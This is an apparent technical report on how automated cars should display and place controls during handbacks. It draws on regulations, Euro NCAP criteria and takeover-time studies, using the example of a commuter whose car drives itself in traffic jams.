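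Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want firmer rules for handbacks. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises their October 2026 proposals, the car would have to signal to more than one of the user's senses throughout the deactivation procedure. If the car had started the procedure and the user was not re-engaging as expected, the warnings would have to escalate. The car would also suspend any activity it provided only because automated driving was on, such as a film on its own screen, but the rule would not cover a film on the commuter's phone. Music and navigation could continue if the car also allowed them during manual driving.

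Another of these proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would not count an advance notice to prepare for a handback as the start of the deactivation procedure. The car could then show the demister control minutes before the handback without having to sound a full takeover alarm.

The new framework requires no colour or symbol comparable to those in the older Regulation No. 157, and Sidley notes that it does not mandate any specific technology. Regulation No. 157 requires a dedicated symbol for the active system and an indication that the user can notice in peripheral vision, with one covering part of the steering wheel's rim given as an example. During a takeover request, the car must show a picture of hands and the steering control. This picture shows the user which control to use and what to do with it, but it applies only to a system whose user can take the wheel.

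### Applying the design principles to controls

Carsten and Martens count the controls as part of the human-machine interface because controls carry information in both directions. For example, a driver steers the car with the wheel and feels resistance in return. Carsten and Martens also set six goals for the interface of an automated vehicle, each of which can be applied to a single button or pedal.

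| Goal | What it means for a control |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the car's capabilities and status | One glance shows whether the control works and what it will do |
| Correctly calibrated trust | A control that looks active does what its label promises |
| Appropriate attention and intervention | The car highlights a control in time for the user to act |
| Few automation surprises | The result of an input is predictable, and the car explains any exception |
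| Comfort | The user can find the way out of automated driving without a stressful search |
| Usability | The user can operate the control with little effort |

Carsten and Martens distinguish two forms of automation surprise. The car may fail to do something the driver expects, such as speeding up after the speed limit rises, or it may do something unexpected, such as accelerating towards a bend. They see no apparent safety risk in the first but say that designers must always avoid the second. The BMW's accelerator does not fit this distinction well, because the missing response put the driver at risk. When people use a control in an emergency, a failure to respond can be as serious as a wrong response.

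Their paper also accepts that a system may sometimes ignore an input to improve safety. The car should then immediately show that it received the input and why it is ignoring it. Otherwise the user may press harder or think the control is broken.

They also draw on ecological interface design, a method that tries to let people act by skill or familiar rules instead of working out an answer. A lit steering wheel during a takeover request prompts a familiar movement, whereas a driver has to interpret the message "lateral control requires driver engagement" before acting. Carsten and Martens similarly object to showing SAE levels on the dashboard, because drivers want to know whether the car will steer, change lanes or overtake, and they can't learn that from "Level 3".

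Souman and colleagues organise their guidelines by what a system does, from giving information to warning, assisting and automating. Most are meant for cars that a person is driving or supervising, and they come largely from earlier guidelines and expert discussion, so they are better as a checklist than as proof that a design works. Souman and colleagues recommend displaying the system's state continuously, in a form that the user can check with one glance or one finger movement. Checking with a finger is useful for controls that people find by touch, such as a switch with a distinct raised shape that the driver can identify without looking down.

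The guidelines also call for protection against accidental activation, through better placement or a two-step action. Two-step actions make prompts more important, because a control can look broken to someone who knows only one step. If the commuter presses a switch that needs two presses, the display should immediately prompt for the second.

Souman and colleagues recommend using no more than five colours for system states, excluding black and white, and warn against pairing red with green or blue with yellow. A designer might choose green for assistance, blue for automated driving, yellow for an approaching handback and red for a takeover request. That scheme stays within the limit but includes both of those pairs. Different symbols or a flashing light can distinguish the states for colour-blind users.

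MEDIATOR, an EU-funded research project that SWOV coordinated from 2019 to 2023, designed its interface around time. The system estimated how long the automation could keep driving and how long the person would need to become fit to drive, then used those estimates to decide which of them should drive. The modes reflected what the person could do. In "driver standby" they could do other things but had to remain available, while "time to sleep" was for periods of automated driving long enough for them to sleep.

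A control's status can be more useful if it includes how long that status will last. "Automated driving for another eight minutes" helps a commuter decide whether to start a phone call, and the car can use the same estimate to decide when to show controls for things that take time to work, such as the demister. Carsten and Martens also recommend a countdown before a required takeover and an explanation of why the system cannot continue. But a countdown based on a bad estimate could encourage someone to put off preparing, so the display should distinguish a known motorway exit from a guess about when a queue will clear.

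### Words, symbols, light, sound and touch

Each means of presentation suits some parts of the message better than others.

| Means | What it conveys well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An exact action or a reason | The user is looking elsewhere, has little time or does not read the language |
| Symbol | A familiar mode or control | The symbol is unfamiliar or changes too subtly |
| Light on the control | Where the control is | Sunlight washes it out, or the user cannot see the control |
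| Sound | That something needs attention now | The sound does not identify the control, or the user cannot hear it |
| Vibration or force | A connection with the part that moves | The user is not touching that part |
| Speech | The name of a control, without needing the user's eyes | The sentence takes too long, or a conversation masks it |

Drivers can easily miss a visual change. Carsten and Martens describe a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class in which a steering wheel symbol changed from green to grey when automated steering was on but not working properly. Some cars of that period made no sound when the steering assistance stopped. A driver watching the road might notice the change only when the car began to drift, and a fallback user reading a book would be even less likely to see the symbol change.

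Sound solves that problem, but the user still has to find the right control. For urgent messages, Souman and colleagues recommend combining sound with a cue to another sense and directing the user to the source of the hazard. In a takeover, the commuter needs to look at the road and take the wheel, but a chime from the central screen could draw their eyes to the screen instead.

Vibration is more specific when it comes through the control itself. In the guidelines' lane-keeping example, vibration in the steering wheel suggests a steering movement. The guidelines add that a force on the wheel is easier to detect and more informative than a general vibration. But drivers can feel these cues only if they are holding the wheel. The commuter has both hands on a laptop, so a vibrating seat would get their attention sooner, and a light on the wheel could then show them where to put their hands.

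Speech might have been the quickest way to alert the BMW driver, who was watching the growing gap ahead. "Hold the wheel" takes about a second to say, and the driver doesn't have to search the dashboard. Speech works poorly for a list of five things to check, and a short sound should come before the spoken message if the user may be asleep or in conversation.

Timing also differs between cars. Carsten and Martens compared how four cars with driver assistance responded when drivers took their hands off the wheel. The times below are approximate and are for models of that period.

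| Car | First visual warning | First sound | If the driver still did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | 4 seconds | By 25–40 seconds | Automated steering switched off with the sound |
| Volvo V90 | 12 seconds | 17 seconds | System switched off at 22 seconds |
| Mercedes E-Class | 30 seconds | 1 minute | Warnings intensified and the car stopped in its lane |
| Tesla Model S | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 15 seconds | Car braked at about 3 minutes 30 seconds |

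A driver who had learned in the Tesla to assume that all was well unless a warning appeared would have needed a different habit in the BMW, so a familiar symbol alone can't make two cars equally easy to understand. The comparison doesn't show which sequence was safest, because it records what the cars did and not how well drivers responded.

More recent work has tried to measure understanding directly. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a presentation on the Clear and Unambiguous Questionnaire, which uses nine items to measure separately whether users perceive an interface and whether they comprehend it. In online surveys and simulator experiments with 23 and 38 people, the questionnaire could distinguish clear from unclear designs for Level 2 and Level 3. A bright light on a control might score well for perception but badly for comprehension if nobody knows what the colour means.

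Two 2025 studies, the online study of 45 displays and the Gothenburg drives, give some reason to be cautious about how much better graphics can help. Neither measured the separate effects of lighting a particular control, adding speech or vibrating the seat, so they can't show which combination would have helped the BMW driver. A designer would need to test the combinations directly.

### Does more information help or distract?

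A dashboard that highlighted every useful control would soon stop helping the driver. Souman and colleagues warn that any display or message distracts to some degree, and recommend holding back less urgent messages when the driver is busy. They add that annoying alerts may lead people to switch a system off. Few drivers joining a traffic queue could use a live list of every condition for using BMW's Personal Pilot, even though the list would be accurate.

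Carsten and Martens have a similar concern about a Tesla display that showed the surrounding vehicles and lane markings. They think it helps build trust but is too detailed for a Level 2 driver, who should be looking outside. It also shows only what the system has detected, so the driver still has to spot what the system has missed. They think such a display would suit Levels 3 and 4 better. A fallback user has more time to look at it, but it still doesn't show how to take over.

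There is also good evidence against showing too little. With the systems that disengaged silently, drivers had to discover the change from the car's movement. The BMW's message about hand position puzzled TNO's testers. In both cases, a short extra prompt could have prevented a longer period of confusion.

People also find other things to look at. The 2018 paper describes a simulator experiment by Carsten and others in which participants could choose their own activities during highly automated driving. Those who had previously experienced hands-off lane keeping with adaptive cruise control watched a video for 43 per cent of their motorway driving time. A nearly empty dashboard would not have kept their eyes on the road, and an unobtrusive symbol would not have reliably caught their attention.

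The amount of information matters less than when it arrives. While the car drives itself, the commuter has time to read why the system will soon reach its limit, but in an urgent takeover they need a few words and an obvious control. Souman and colleagues recommend giving the reason beforehand when there is time, limiting the urgent message to the required response, and postponing any remaining explanation until the situation is no longer critical.

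A small permanent display of the user's role is preferable, with further information shown only when the user needs to act or asks for it. The car should also avoid using the same strong signal for every event. If the same chime announces the start of automated driving, a new podcast and a takeover request, the commuter may reasonably ignore all three.

### The commuter's four displays

The traffic-jam commute shows how these choices work together. An "inactive" control is marked as unavailable, while a "quiet" control works but does not draw attention. Whether the car should also move or hide an inactive control is a separate question.

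| Display | Prominent | Available but quiet | Marked inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature available | Button to start automated driving | Steering wheel, pedals, indicators, horn, wipers, demister, seat adjustment, call for help | Request for a safe stop |
| System driving | Switch to end automated driving, request for a safe stop | Steering wheel, pedals, indicators, horn, wipers, demister, call for help | Seat adjustment |
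| Handback approaching | Demister if needed during the advance notice; steering wheel and brake once the request starts | Accelerator, indicators, horn, wipers, switch to end automated driving, request for a safe stop, call for help | Seat adjustment, controls for the car's own films |
| User driving | Any control the conditions require, such as wipers in drizzle | Steering wheel, pedals, indicators, horn, demister, seat adjustment, assistance button, call for help | Button to start the traffic-jam feature, request for a safe stop |

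**Feature available.** The commuter is still driving and has just reached the back of a queue, where the cars ahead may brake suddenly. Because the offer of automated driving is not urgent, the car can wait a few seconds until the traffic settles, then light the start button and show a short message near the commuter's line of sight, without an alarm. When the commuter presses the button, "You are driving" stays on the display until the system confirms that it has taken over. If automated driving does not start, the message should give a reason the commuter can use, such as "Not available in rain".

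**System driving.** A steady light around the instrument display shows that the car is driving, with the words "Be ready to take over" beside it. The switch that ends automated driving and the control that asks the car to pull over safely are both prominent. They need different shapes and labels because a commuter who feels faint and wants to stop could use the wrong one and end up in charge of a moving car.

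The steering wheel and brake work throughout, so the car must not grey them out because nobody is using them. The accelerator is harder to display correctly if it works only when the driver grips the wheel. Lighting it would suggest that it is ready to use, but marking it inactive would be wrong if the driver is already holding the wheel. The car can leave it unmarked and give the message "Hold the wheel" if the driver presses it without enough grip. The indicator lever needs a similar message in a car where using it triggers a takeover request.

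**Handback approaching.** If the car can predict the end of the queue, it first gives advance notice, such as "You will need to drive in about four minutes". This gives the commuter time to finish a message and put the laptop away. The demister becomes prominent only if the glass needs clearing and the automatic system has not cleared it.

When the takeover request begins, the display becomes simpler. The car stops the film on its own screen and removes the explanation about thinning traffic. A light moves to the wheel, a sound and a vibration in the seat get the commuter's attention, and the message changes to "Take the wheel and look ahead". Because the brake pedal is out of sight, the display could add a small picture of a foot on the brake beside the picture of hands on the wheel. The picture must clearly show where the foot should be, since a commuter who took it as an order to brake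 could surprise the driver behind. If the commuter doesn't respond, the signals get stronger without adding words.

**User driving.** The display changes to "You are driving" only when the system has finished handing over control. The light on the wheel goes out, and a separate symbol shows that driver assistance is off. The assistance button remains available, but the car does not highlight it during the first few seconds, while the commuter is still taking in the traffic. The start button for the traffic-jam feature is inactive because the road ahead is clear. If drizzle has begun and the automatic wipers have not come on, the wiper control may light up. The driving controls otherwise need no highlighting because the commuter is now using them.

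## Should controls stay in fixed places or change with the driving mode?

The commuter's four displays make each control more or less prominent without moving it. Some designers want the layout to change too, because when nobody is steering, the wheel takes up space the commuter could use for a laptop, and driving buttons on the central screen leave less room for a film.

### The arguments for moving controls and for leaving them

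Nobody can accidentally operate a control that is out of reach. A sleeping passenger cannot kick a pedal that has withdrawn into the floor, so the car does not need a way to detect whether a kick was deliberate. Passengers may also find the stop-request control faster when fewer controls are visible.

People who drive the same car every day find most of its controls by habit and touch. They reach for the indicator lever where it was last time. If it has moved, they have to look for it, and they have little time to do that when the car hands back control.

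Hiding controls can also remove a choice that users want. *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users* (Terken and Pfleging, 2020) compares how a human driver and a cautious automated car would handle everyday situations. In one, the car is behind two slow lorries shortly before its exit. A driver might overtake them, but the automated car would probably stay in lane. Without a control for requesting the manoeuvre, a user who wants to overtake has to switch the automation off. Terken and Pfleging think this is a poor option for someone under stress, such as a man driving his wife to hospital to give birth.

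Terken and Pfleging's argument is conceptual, but they cite a simulator study by Habibovic and colleagues in which participants wanted to influence overtaking and parking. Those participants had nothing else to do during the drive, so they may have been keener to intervene than someone watching a film. Terken and Pfleging would leave the steering and pedal work to the system, so users would need only a button for "overtake", not a steering wheel.

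### What happens when menus rearrange themselves

Most of the experimental evidence on moving controls comes from desktop software. In *Dynamic versus Static Menus* (1989), Mitchell and Shneiderman had 63 people do two sets of tasks with menus that either kept a fixed order or moved frequently chosen items towards the top. People with the moving menus were slower in the first set, but there was no difference in the second. Of all participants, 81 per cent preferred the fixed order.

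*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested three menus with 27 people. Each menu had four items in a separate section at the top. In one menu these items never changed, in another the software chose them based on how recently and often the person had used them, and in the third the person chose them. People were significantly faster with the fixed menu than with the one the software rearranged, but most preferred the one they could arrange themselves.

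Adaptation works better when the software correctly guesses which controls people need. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested a toolbar that copied the buttons a person was likely to need next into a special area. One version guessed correctly 50 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. People worked faster with the more accurate version, used the special area more and were more satisfied. The original buttons stayed where they were, so a wrong guess did little harm.

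A simple calculation shows why the cost of a wrong guess matters. Suppose a correct guess saves *s* seconds, a wrong one costs *c* seconds, and the software is right with probability *p*. Moving the control saves time on average only if

*p* > *c* / (*s* + *c*)

If a correct guess saves half a second and a wrong one wastes half a second, the software has to be right more than half the time to save time on average. If a wrong guess wastes three seconds because the driver has to search the dashboard, the software has to be right more than 86 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and looking only at the average can mean overlooking the case that matters most, such as the one time in a year when somebody needs the horn.

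A car has an advantage over the desktop software because the driving computer reports the driving mode, so the car does not have to infer it from past clicks. While automated driving is on, almost certainly nobody needs the button that starts it. What the person will want to do next is much harder to predict. For example, a fallback user who sees a motorcycle may reach for the brake even though the mode gives no reason to expect it.

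Other differences make moving controls riskier in a car. Desktop users look at the menu while they choose from it, and a wrong click usually loses them only a second or so. The main results of these experiments are about time and preference, so they are little help in predicting how often a driver would press the wrong control. The software also favoured frequent actions, and a car that did the same would make the rarely used emergency call harder to find.

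Findlater and McGrenere (2008) compared adaptive menus on small and desktop-sized screens in an experiment with 36 people. Accurate adaptation helped more on the small screen, which favours changing layouts on a crowded dashboard. But it also left people less aware of the other menu items. This matters for rarely used controls such as the stop request, because a passenger who has never noticed it during an ordinary trip is less likely to think of it when something goes wrong.

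### Buttons and touchscreens in moving cars

A touchscreen's layout is easy to change, but the driver can't feel where its buttons are. In 2022 the Swedish car magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed drivers at 110 km/h on an airfield as they did tasks that included turning up the heating, starting the defroster and tuning the radio. In a 2005 Volvo V70 with physical buttons, the tasks took 10 seconds, and the car covered about 300 metres in that time. In the slowest of eleven newer cars, an MG Marvel R, they took 44.6 seconds and almost 1.4 kilometres.

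The magazine's test compared whole cars, which differed in much more than their buttons. Drivers needed only 13.7 seconds in a Volvo C40, which relies heavily on a touchscreen. A screen with few layers can evidently be almost as quick to use as a dashboard full of buttons, at least for drivers who have had time to learn it, as these had.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute (2025) measured the effect of driving on touchscreen use more directly, by having 16 people use a touchscreen in a driving simulator. Their speed and accuracy on the screen were 58 per cent worse than when they were not driving, and they drifted within their lane 42 per cent more. The experiment did not include physical buttons, which would probably have caused some distraction too.

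A physical control is not always easier to use. In *To Twist or Poke?* (2011), Harvey, Stanton and colleagues compared a touchscreen with a rotary knob that moved a selection on a separate screen. The knob was less usable, partly because people had trouble relating its movement to what happened on the screen. Drivers who find a knob by touch still have to look at the screen if the knob's function depends on what is selected there. The two levers that Endsley confused in a Tesla were also physical controls in fixed places.

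Moving a control from one place to another contributed to a fatal collision at sea in 2017. The crew of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* tried to move control of the engines to another console and unintentionally moved the steering as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The consoles used touchscreens, and the US Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles. Fatigue and poor training also contributed, and a warship's bridge, unlike a car, has several operators. But the same error could happen in any vehicle where a working control can become inactive while somebody is relying on it.

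### What the rules on location require

UN Regulation No. 121 and its US equivalent, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 101, deal with where controls go and how the driver recognises them. The UN regulation covers hand controls, tell-tales and indicators (here, displays such as the speedometer). Under both, if a car has a listed control, a driver wearing a seat belt must be able to operate it. For many controls, the rules also prescribe a symbol and lighting at night.

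Neither set of rules bans touchscreens or specifies exactly where each control must go on the dashboard. FMVSS 101 allows a control with several functions if an associated display identifies them. If that display has layers, the top layer must identify each system the driver can operate with the control. A manufacturer can therefore move the demister from a button to a menu and still comply.

The UN forum considered changing No. 121 for automated vehicles as part of its June 2026 package. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists No. 121 among the regulations up for amendment, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the forum adopted amendments of this kind. The objection period is the same as for No. 185.

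The changes to No. 121 cover three groups of vehicles. Category Y vehicles carry no occupants. Category X vehicles have no manual mode above 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, but the wording implies that they carry people. Vehicles in the third group, like the commuter's car, have an automated driving system and a manual mode above that speed.

An April 2026 draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have exempted all category Y vehicles and those category X vehicles that nobody on board can drive. For category X vehicles that someone can drive from a place other than a driver's seat, perhaps to move them around a depot, manufacturers could have met alternative requirements by demonstrating equivalent safety. The final proposal replaced this draft and amends the scope and the basic requirements for the same three groups. The April summary mentions no exemption for the commuter's car, so the car's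 designer should assume that the ordinary rules still apply.

Those rules also limit how much a designer can change the lighting. Amendments adopted in 2023 and 2025 allow control labels to be unlit in bright daylight, or in an electric vehicle that is not in driving conditions if the driver has deliberately turned the lighting off. Neither exception covers a car driving itself at night. The designer could dim the wiper switch's label during automated driving, but should not assume that the car may turn the label's lighting off.

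### Physical controls in Europe and China

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes further than the UN rules. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a "direct physical input" as a control that moves when the driver operates it, that the driver can find by touch with little or no need to look away from the road, and that gives feedback the driver can feel. For some functions, the control must also be in an expected location. A Chinese draft standard takes a similar approach.

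| Control | Euro NCAP, to earn the points | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators, hazard lights, horn, gear selector, emergency call | Physical, in an expected location | Physical |
| Windscreen wipers and washer, manual mode | Physical, in an expected location | Physical |
| Front demister | Physical, or a touch control that is always accessible | Physical |
| Switching driver assistance on or off | Physical, or a touch control that is always accessible | Physical |
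| Windows | Physical, or a touch control that is always accessible | Physical |

Euro NCAP requires touch controls to be easy to distinguish. On a screen, each touch area must normally measure at least 10 by 10 millimetres, with 4 millimetres between neighbouring areas. Euro NCAP may accept a control without moving parts in place of a physical one, but only if the control always responds, including to cold, wet or gloved fingers.

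Manufacturers do not have to meet these criteria. General vehicle controls earn up to 5 of the 30 points for driver engagement. The group with the indicators and horn is worth only one point, which a car loses if any function in the group fails. A car without physical controls for key functions can still earn five stars, though it is harder, according to Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*.

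Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) reported in August that China's industry ministry had released a draft for comment that would require dedicated physical controls for 19 functions in all newly manufactured vehicles. According to *China plans to mandate physical controls in cars bans yoke steering wheel* (2026), each control would have to stay in a fixed position, be usable without looking, and give feedback by touch or sound. Basic functions would have to remain available if the vehicle's system crashes or loses power.

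Both sets of criteria cover driving in general and were not designed specifically for someone who was reading a book until the car handed back control. They still apply to that person's car, and some of the reasons for them are stronger during a handback. A driver who has just taken over needs to watch the road, whereas someone who has been driving for twenty minutes knows what the traffic is doing and can choose a quiet moment to look at a screen. If it has begun to rain, a wiper lever in its usual place lets the driver who has just taken over clear the windscreen while looking ahead.

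The criteria are less helpful on what the screen should show. Euro NCAP allows some functions to be up to two steps into a menu, counted from the home screen used while driving. A commuter who has been watching a film may first have to close it, which this count leaves out. The car should therefore restore the driving layout before it hands back the driving, with every touch control where the commuter left it.

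### Steering wheels and pedals that fold away

A layout that changes with the driving mode can even include a retractable steering wheel. Autoliv (2026), a maker of safety equipment, announced in January that it had developed one with the car company Tensor, whose Robocar was due to be ready for volume production in the second half of the year. The wheel folds into the instrument panel when the car's Level 4 feature takes over. BriefGlance's *The Disappearing Wheel* reports that the pedals also retract and the central display slides.

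Such designs are easier with steer-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace the shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels. S&P Global's *Supplier Soundbytes* notes that the steering wheel can then retract, stay still, or behave differently in each driving mode. A steering wheel that stays still is less likely to catch on a laptop. But it may be pointing straight ahead while the car rounds a bend, so it has to turn to match before a person can safely steer.

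The airbags also have to change with the driving mode. According to Supercar Blondie's *This steering wheel literally disappears into the dashboard*, the Tensor car uses the airbag in the wheel during manual driving and enables one in the instrument panel when the wheel is folded away. A crash while the wheel is halfway out would be harder to handle, because the wheel may block one airbag and not yet be in the right position for the other.

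Bringing the controls back while the car is moving would need roughly this order:

1. The automated driving system confirms that it can keep driving, or stop safely, until the whole process is finished.
2. The user moves the seat into the driving position and clears away anything in the path of the wheel or pedals, and the car checks both.
3. The wheel and pedals extend and lock, and sensors confirm that they have locked.
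4. The car switches to the airbag in the steering wheel.
5. With steer-by-wire, the car turns the steering wheel to match the front wheels and tests the electronic link. It also checks that nobody's foot is already on a pedal.
6. The display asks the user to take the wheel.
7. The system hands over only after the user has taken hold of the wheel and is watching the road.

If the prompt to take the wheel came before the wheel had locked, the user might pull on a moving part. If the pedals became active before the car had checked them, a foot resting in the wrong place could make the car accelerate during handover. If any step fails, the system has to keep driving or stop the car, and tell the user that they are not in control.

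Bringing back a retracted wheel and pedals takes time. Suppose the user needs 8 seconds to clear away a laptop and sit up, the wheel and pedals need 5 seconds to extend and lock, the checks take 2 seconds, and the user needs another 10 to take over. The car then has to start the process 25 seconds before the handback. It can do that before a planned motorway exit, but it may not have 25 seconds if a sensor has just failed.

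A retracting wheel suits an ADSF-2 feature much better than an ADSF-1 feature, because an ADSF-2 feature can stop the car without help. A retracting wheel would also be very hard to reconcile with the override rules in Regulation No. 157. The EU's dual mode vehicles avoid the time pressure by changing modes only at a standstill.

Locking a control in place is quicker to reverse than retracting it and keeps the control where the user expects it. In an ADSF-2 car, for example, the pedals could stay in the footwell but not respond until the system has accepted a request to drive. The drawback is that a locked pedal looks like a working one, whereas users can see that a retracted pedal is unavailable.

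### Keeping the place and changing the lighting

A compromise is to keep each control in place but change its lighting, label or prominence with the mode. The best support comes from another desktop study. *Ephemeral Adaptation* (2009), by Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, tested menus in which the items a person was likely to need appeared at once and the rest faded in a moment later, without any item changing position. Across two experiments with 48 people, these menus were faster to use than ordinary ones when the predictions were accurate, and not significantly slower when they were poor. They were also faster than menus that highlighted the likely items.

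A car could imitate this by lighting the control that the user needs a moment before the others. This would shorten the visual search, so it would mainly help with controls that people have to look for, such as a stop request they have never used. Drivers find a wiper lever by touch, so keeping the lever as it is helps them, and lighting it adds little. The experiment also suggests that briefly dimming everything else may help more than adding a highlight to an already busy panel.

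Habit matters less in a robotaxi because most passengers have never ridden in that particular car. A designer could rearrange the passenger screen at each stage of the trip without disrupting anyone's routine. But the button for pulling over should stay in one corner throughout, because a passenger who noticed it at the start of the ride will look there again. Keeping it in the same corner across the fleet would also help repeat passengers.

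Changing a label is riskier than changing the lighting. If a steering wheel button ends automated driving in one mode and starts driver assistance in another, a driver who presses it by habit can get the wrong result even though the button has not moved. The label can safely change from "Available" to "On" because the button still controls the same function. It should not change from one function to another if confusing the two could leave the driver without the help they expect.

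The control must also show its state clearly. In 2016 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.1 million vehicles with an electronic gear selector that sprang back to the same position after every change. Some drivers got out believing they had selected Park, and the car rolled away. The lever was physical and where drivers expected it, but they could no longer tell from its position which gear they were in. A steering wheel that looks and feels the same whether or not it is connected could mislead the commuter in a similar way.

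On present evidence, the compromise is the best of the three options for a car with a fallback user, although none of these experiments tested someone who had just looked up from a book. The wheel, brake, indicators, horn, wipers, demister, switch that ends automated driving, and controls for stopping and calling for help should stay in fixed places. The car can rearrange or hide the film controls and remove the start button from the screen while automated driving is on, provided the button returns to the same place. Designers have more freedom to put away the driving controls in an ADSF-2 car, as long as the car never depends on someone getting them back quickly.

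## How does the display of controls affect a handback?

When the car hands back control, a commuter who has been reading has to stop, work out what the traffic is doing and start driving, perhaps within ten seconds, even if every control is where they left it. A cue that points to the right control can save time, but the commuter may still not know that there is a van alongside.

### From the alarm to steady driving

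A handback has seven steps. The table shows which cues could plausibly shorten each one, and what would still take time.

| Step | Cue that could shorten it | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Sound, vibration in the seat, a film that stops | Very little, if the user is awake |
| Look at the road | Light or message close to the windscreen | Breaking off from a text or a game |
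| Understand the situation | The reason for the request, a marked hazard or free lane | Checking mirrors and judging other cars' speeds |
| Restore posture | Advance notice | Putting down a laptop, moving both feet |
| Reach the wheel and pedals | Lit wheel, picture of hands on the wheel, spoken instruction | The movement itself |
| Confirm the transfer | A message naming what the car is waiting for, such as a firmer grip | The car's own checks |
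| Drive steadily | None, though fading steering support may help | Getting used to the car's speed and steering again |

People don't always take these steps in order, and their hands often reach the wheel before they understand the traffic. In *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) had people in a driving simulator write emails, read news or watch videos before a takeover. They concluded that drivers get ready to steer and brake almost by reflex, but that distraction impairs their grasp of the situation and so how well they drive. A lit steering wheel therefore helps most with getting hands to the wheel, which people already do quickly.

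Looking up helps only if the commuter can see out. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the active system to control the demister, wipers and lights so that the driver can take over at any time. A car approved under the regulation should therefore not have a fogged windscreen at handback, although this requirement does not specify how clear the glass must be.

The regulation requires less at the confirmation step. If the takeover request included a sound, the car may mark the end of automated driving only by removing a symbol or the instruction to take over, which drivers can easily overlook. *Guidelines safe HMI design* (Van Grondelle, Van Egmond and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial from the MEDIATOR project in which six people tried light strips on the windscreen pillars and a head-up display. The participants would have liked confirmation that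 the handover had succeeded. They also didn't know what they were supposed to do after the first "wake-up call", so the designers added a preparation stage with seat vibration and written messages.

### How soon people touch the controls

Most takeover experiments measure the time from the request to the driver's first action. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while participants used a tablet, until an accident blocked their lane. The request came either five or seven seconds before the car would have reached the accident.

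Drivers given five seconds of warning acted after about two seconds, and those given seven acted after about three. The five-second group checked their mirrors less and braked more. If the experimenters had measured only how quickly drivers first responded, the shorter warning would have looked better, although it led to worse driving.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 participants take over when they felt ready, with no obstacle ahead. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The range was much wider than in the urgent experiments, from 2 to 26 seconds without reading and from 3 to 21 seconds with it.

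The driver who took 26 seconds to respond may have been able to take over sooner, but nothing was forcing them to. Their response shows how long some people will take if a calm message lets them choose the moment. An interface that allows only ten seconds has to make that limit obvious.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues analyzed 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They responded later when they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

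The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for deciding how much time to give drivers. It combines urgent and relaxed takeovers, and half or more of the drivers in a study may be slower than its fastest responses suggest. Many participants also knew that the experiment was about takeovers, whereas a commuter may have gone weeks without one.

### How soon they drive well again

In a handback, drivers touch the wheel well before they are driving properly. Vogelpohl, Vollrath and colleagues (2016) looked at several stages of the takeover in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving*, a simulator study for Germany's insurers. The figures below are for heavily distracted drivers.

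| What the driver had done | Time by which 90 per cent had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off automated driving | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at a mirror and the speed display | 12–15 seconds |

Some of these drivers therefore controlled the car for several seconds before checking the mirror or their speed. A prompt to take the wheel does not shorten that delay, and might lengthen it if people respond by switching off the automation before they look around.

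Steering takes longer still to settle. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues compared two ways of ending automated driving in a simulator. The car handed back control either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers watched the road more steadily after the predictable handbacks, and after about ten seconds their steering was steadier too. In both conditions, they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time.

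This favours advance notice over a more insistent alarm. If the commuter knows the motorway exit is four minutes away, they can put the laptop down and start watching the traffic while the car is still driving.

Reaction times can also hide mistakes. TNO's BMW driver first pressed an accelerator that did nothing, but a measure of the time to his first action would have recorded a fast takeover.

### What a different alarm can change

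Some experiments change the alarm without showing the driver which control to use. In *Take-over again* (2017), Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested sound, seat vibration and the two together with 24 people in a simulator. Drivers touched the wheel sooner with the combination than with vibration alone, but there was no significant difference in when they braked or changed lanes.

In the same experiment, some alarms came from the left or right, but the researchers had not told participants what the direction meant. Almost everyone passed the stationary car on the left whichever side the alarm came from, and most had not noticed that the alarm had a direction.

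In *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017) told 18 people what the vibration directions meant and asked them to respond to vibration that either stayed on one side of the seat or moved across it. Accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for the fixed pattern when people were not driving to 74 per cent for the moving pattern when they were driving and doing a demanding mental task, but these differences were not statistically significant. People touched the wheel about 0.2 seconds sooner with the fixed pattern.

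A vibrating seat can therefore convey a direction to a driver who has learned the code. But an error rate of up to 25% would be unacceptable for choosing a lane on a motorway. It is safer to use vibration to get the driver's attention, and words or a picture to explain what to do.

### Lighting the wheel and naming the action

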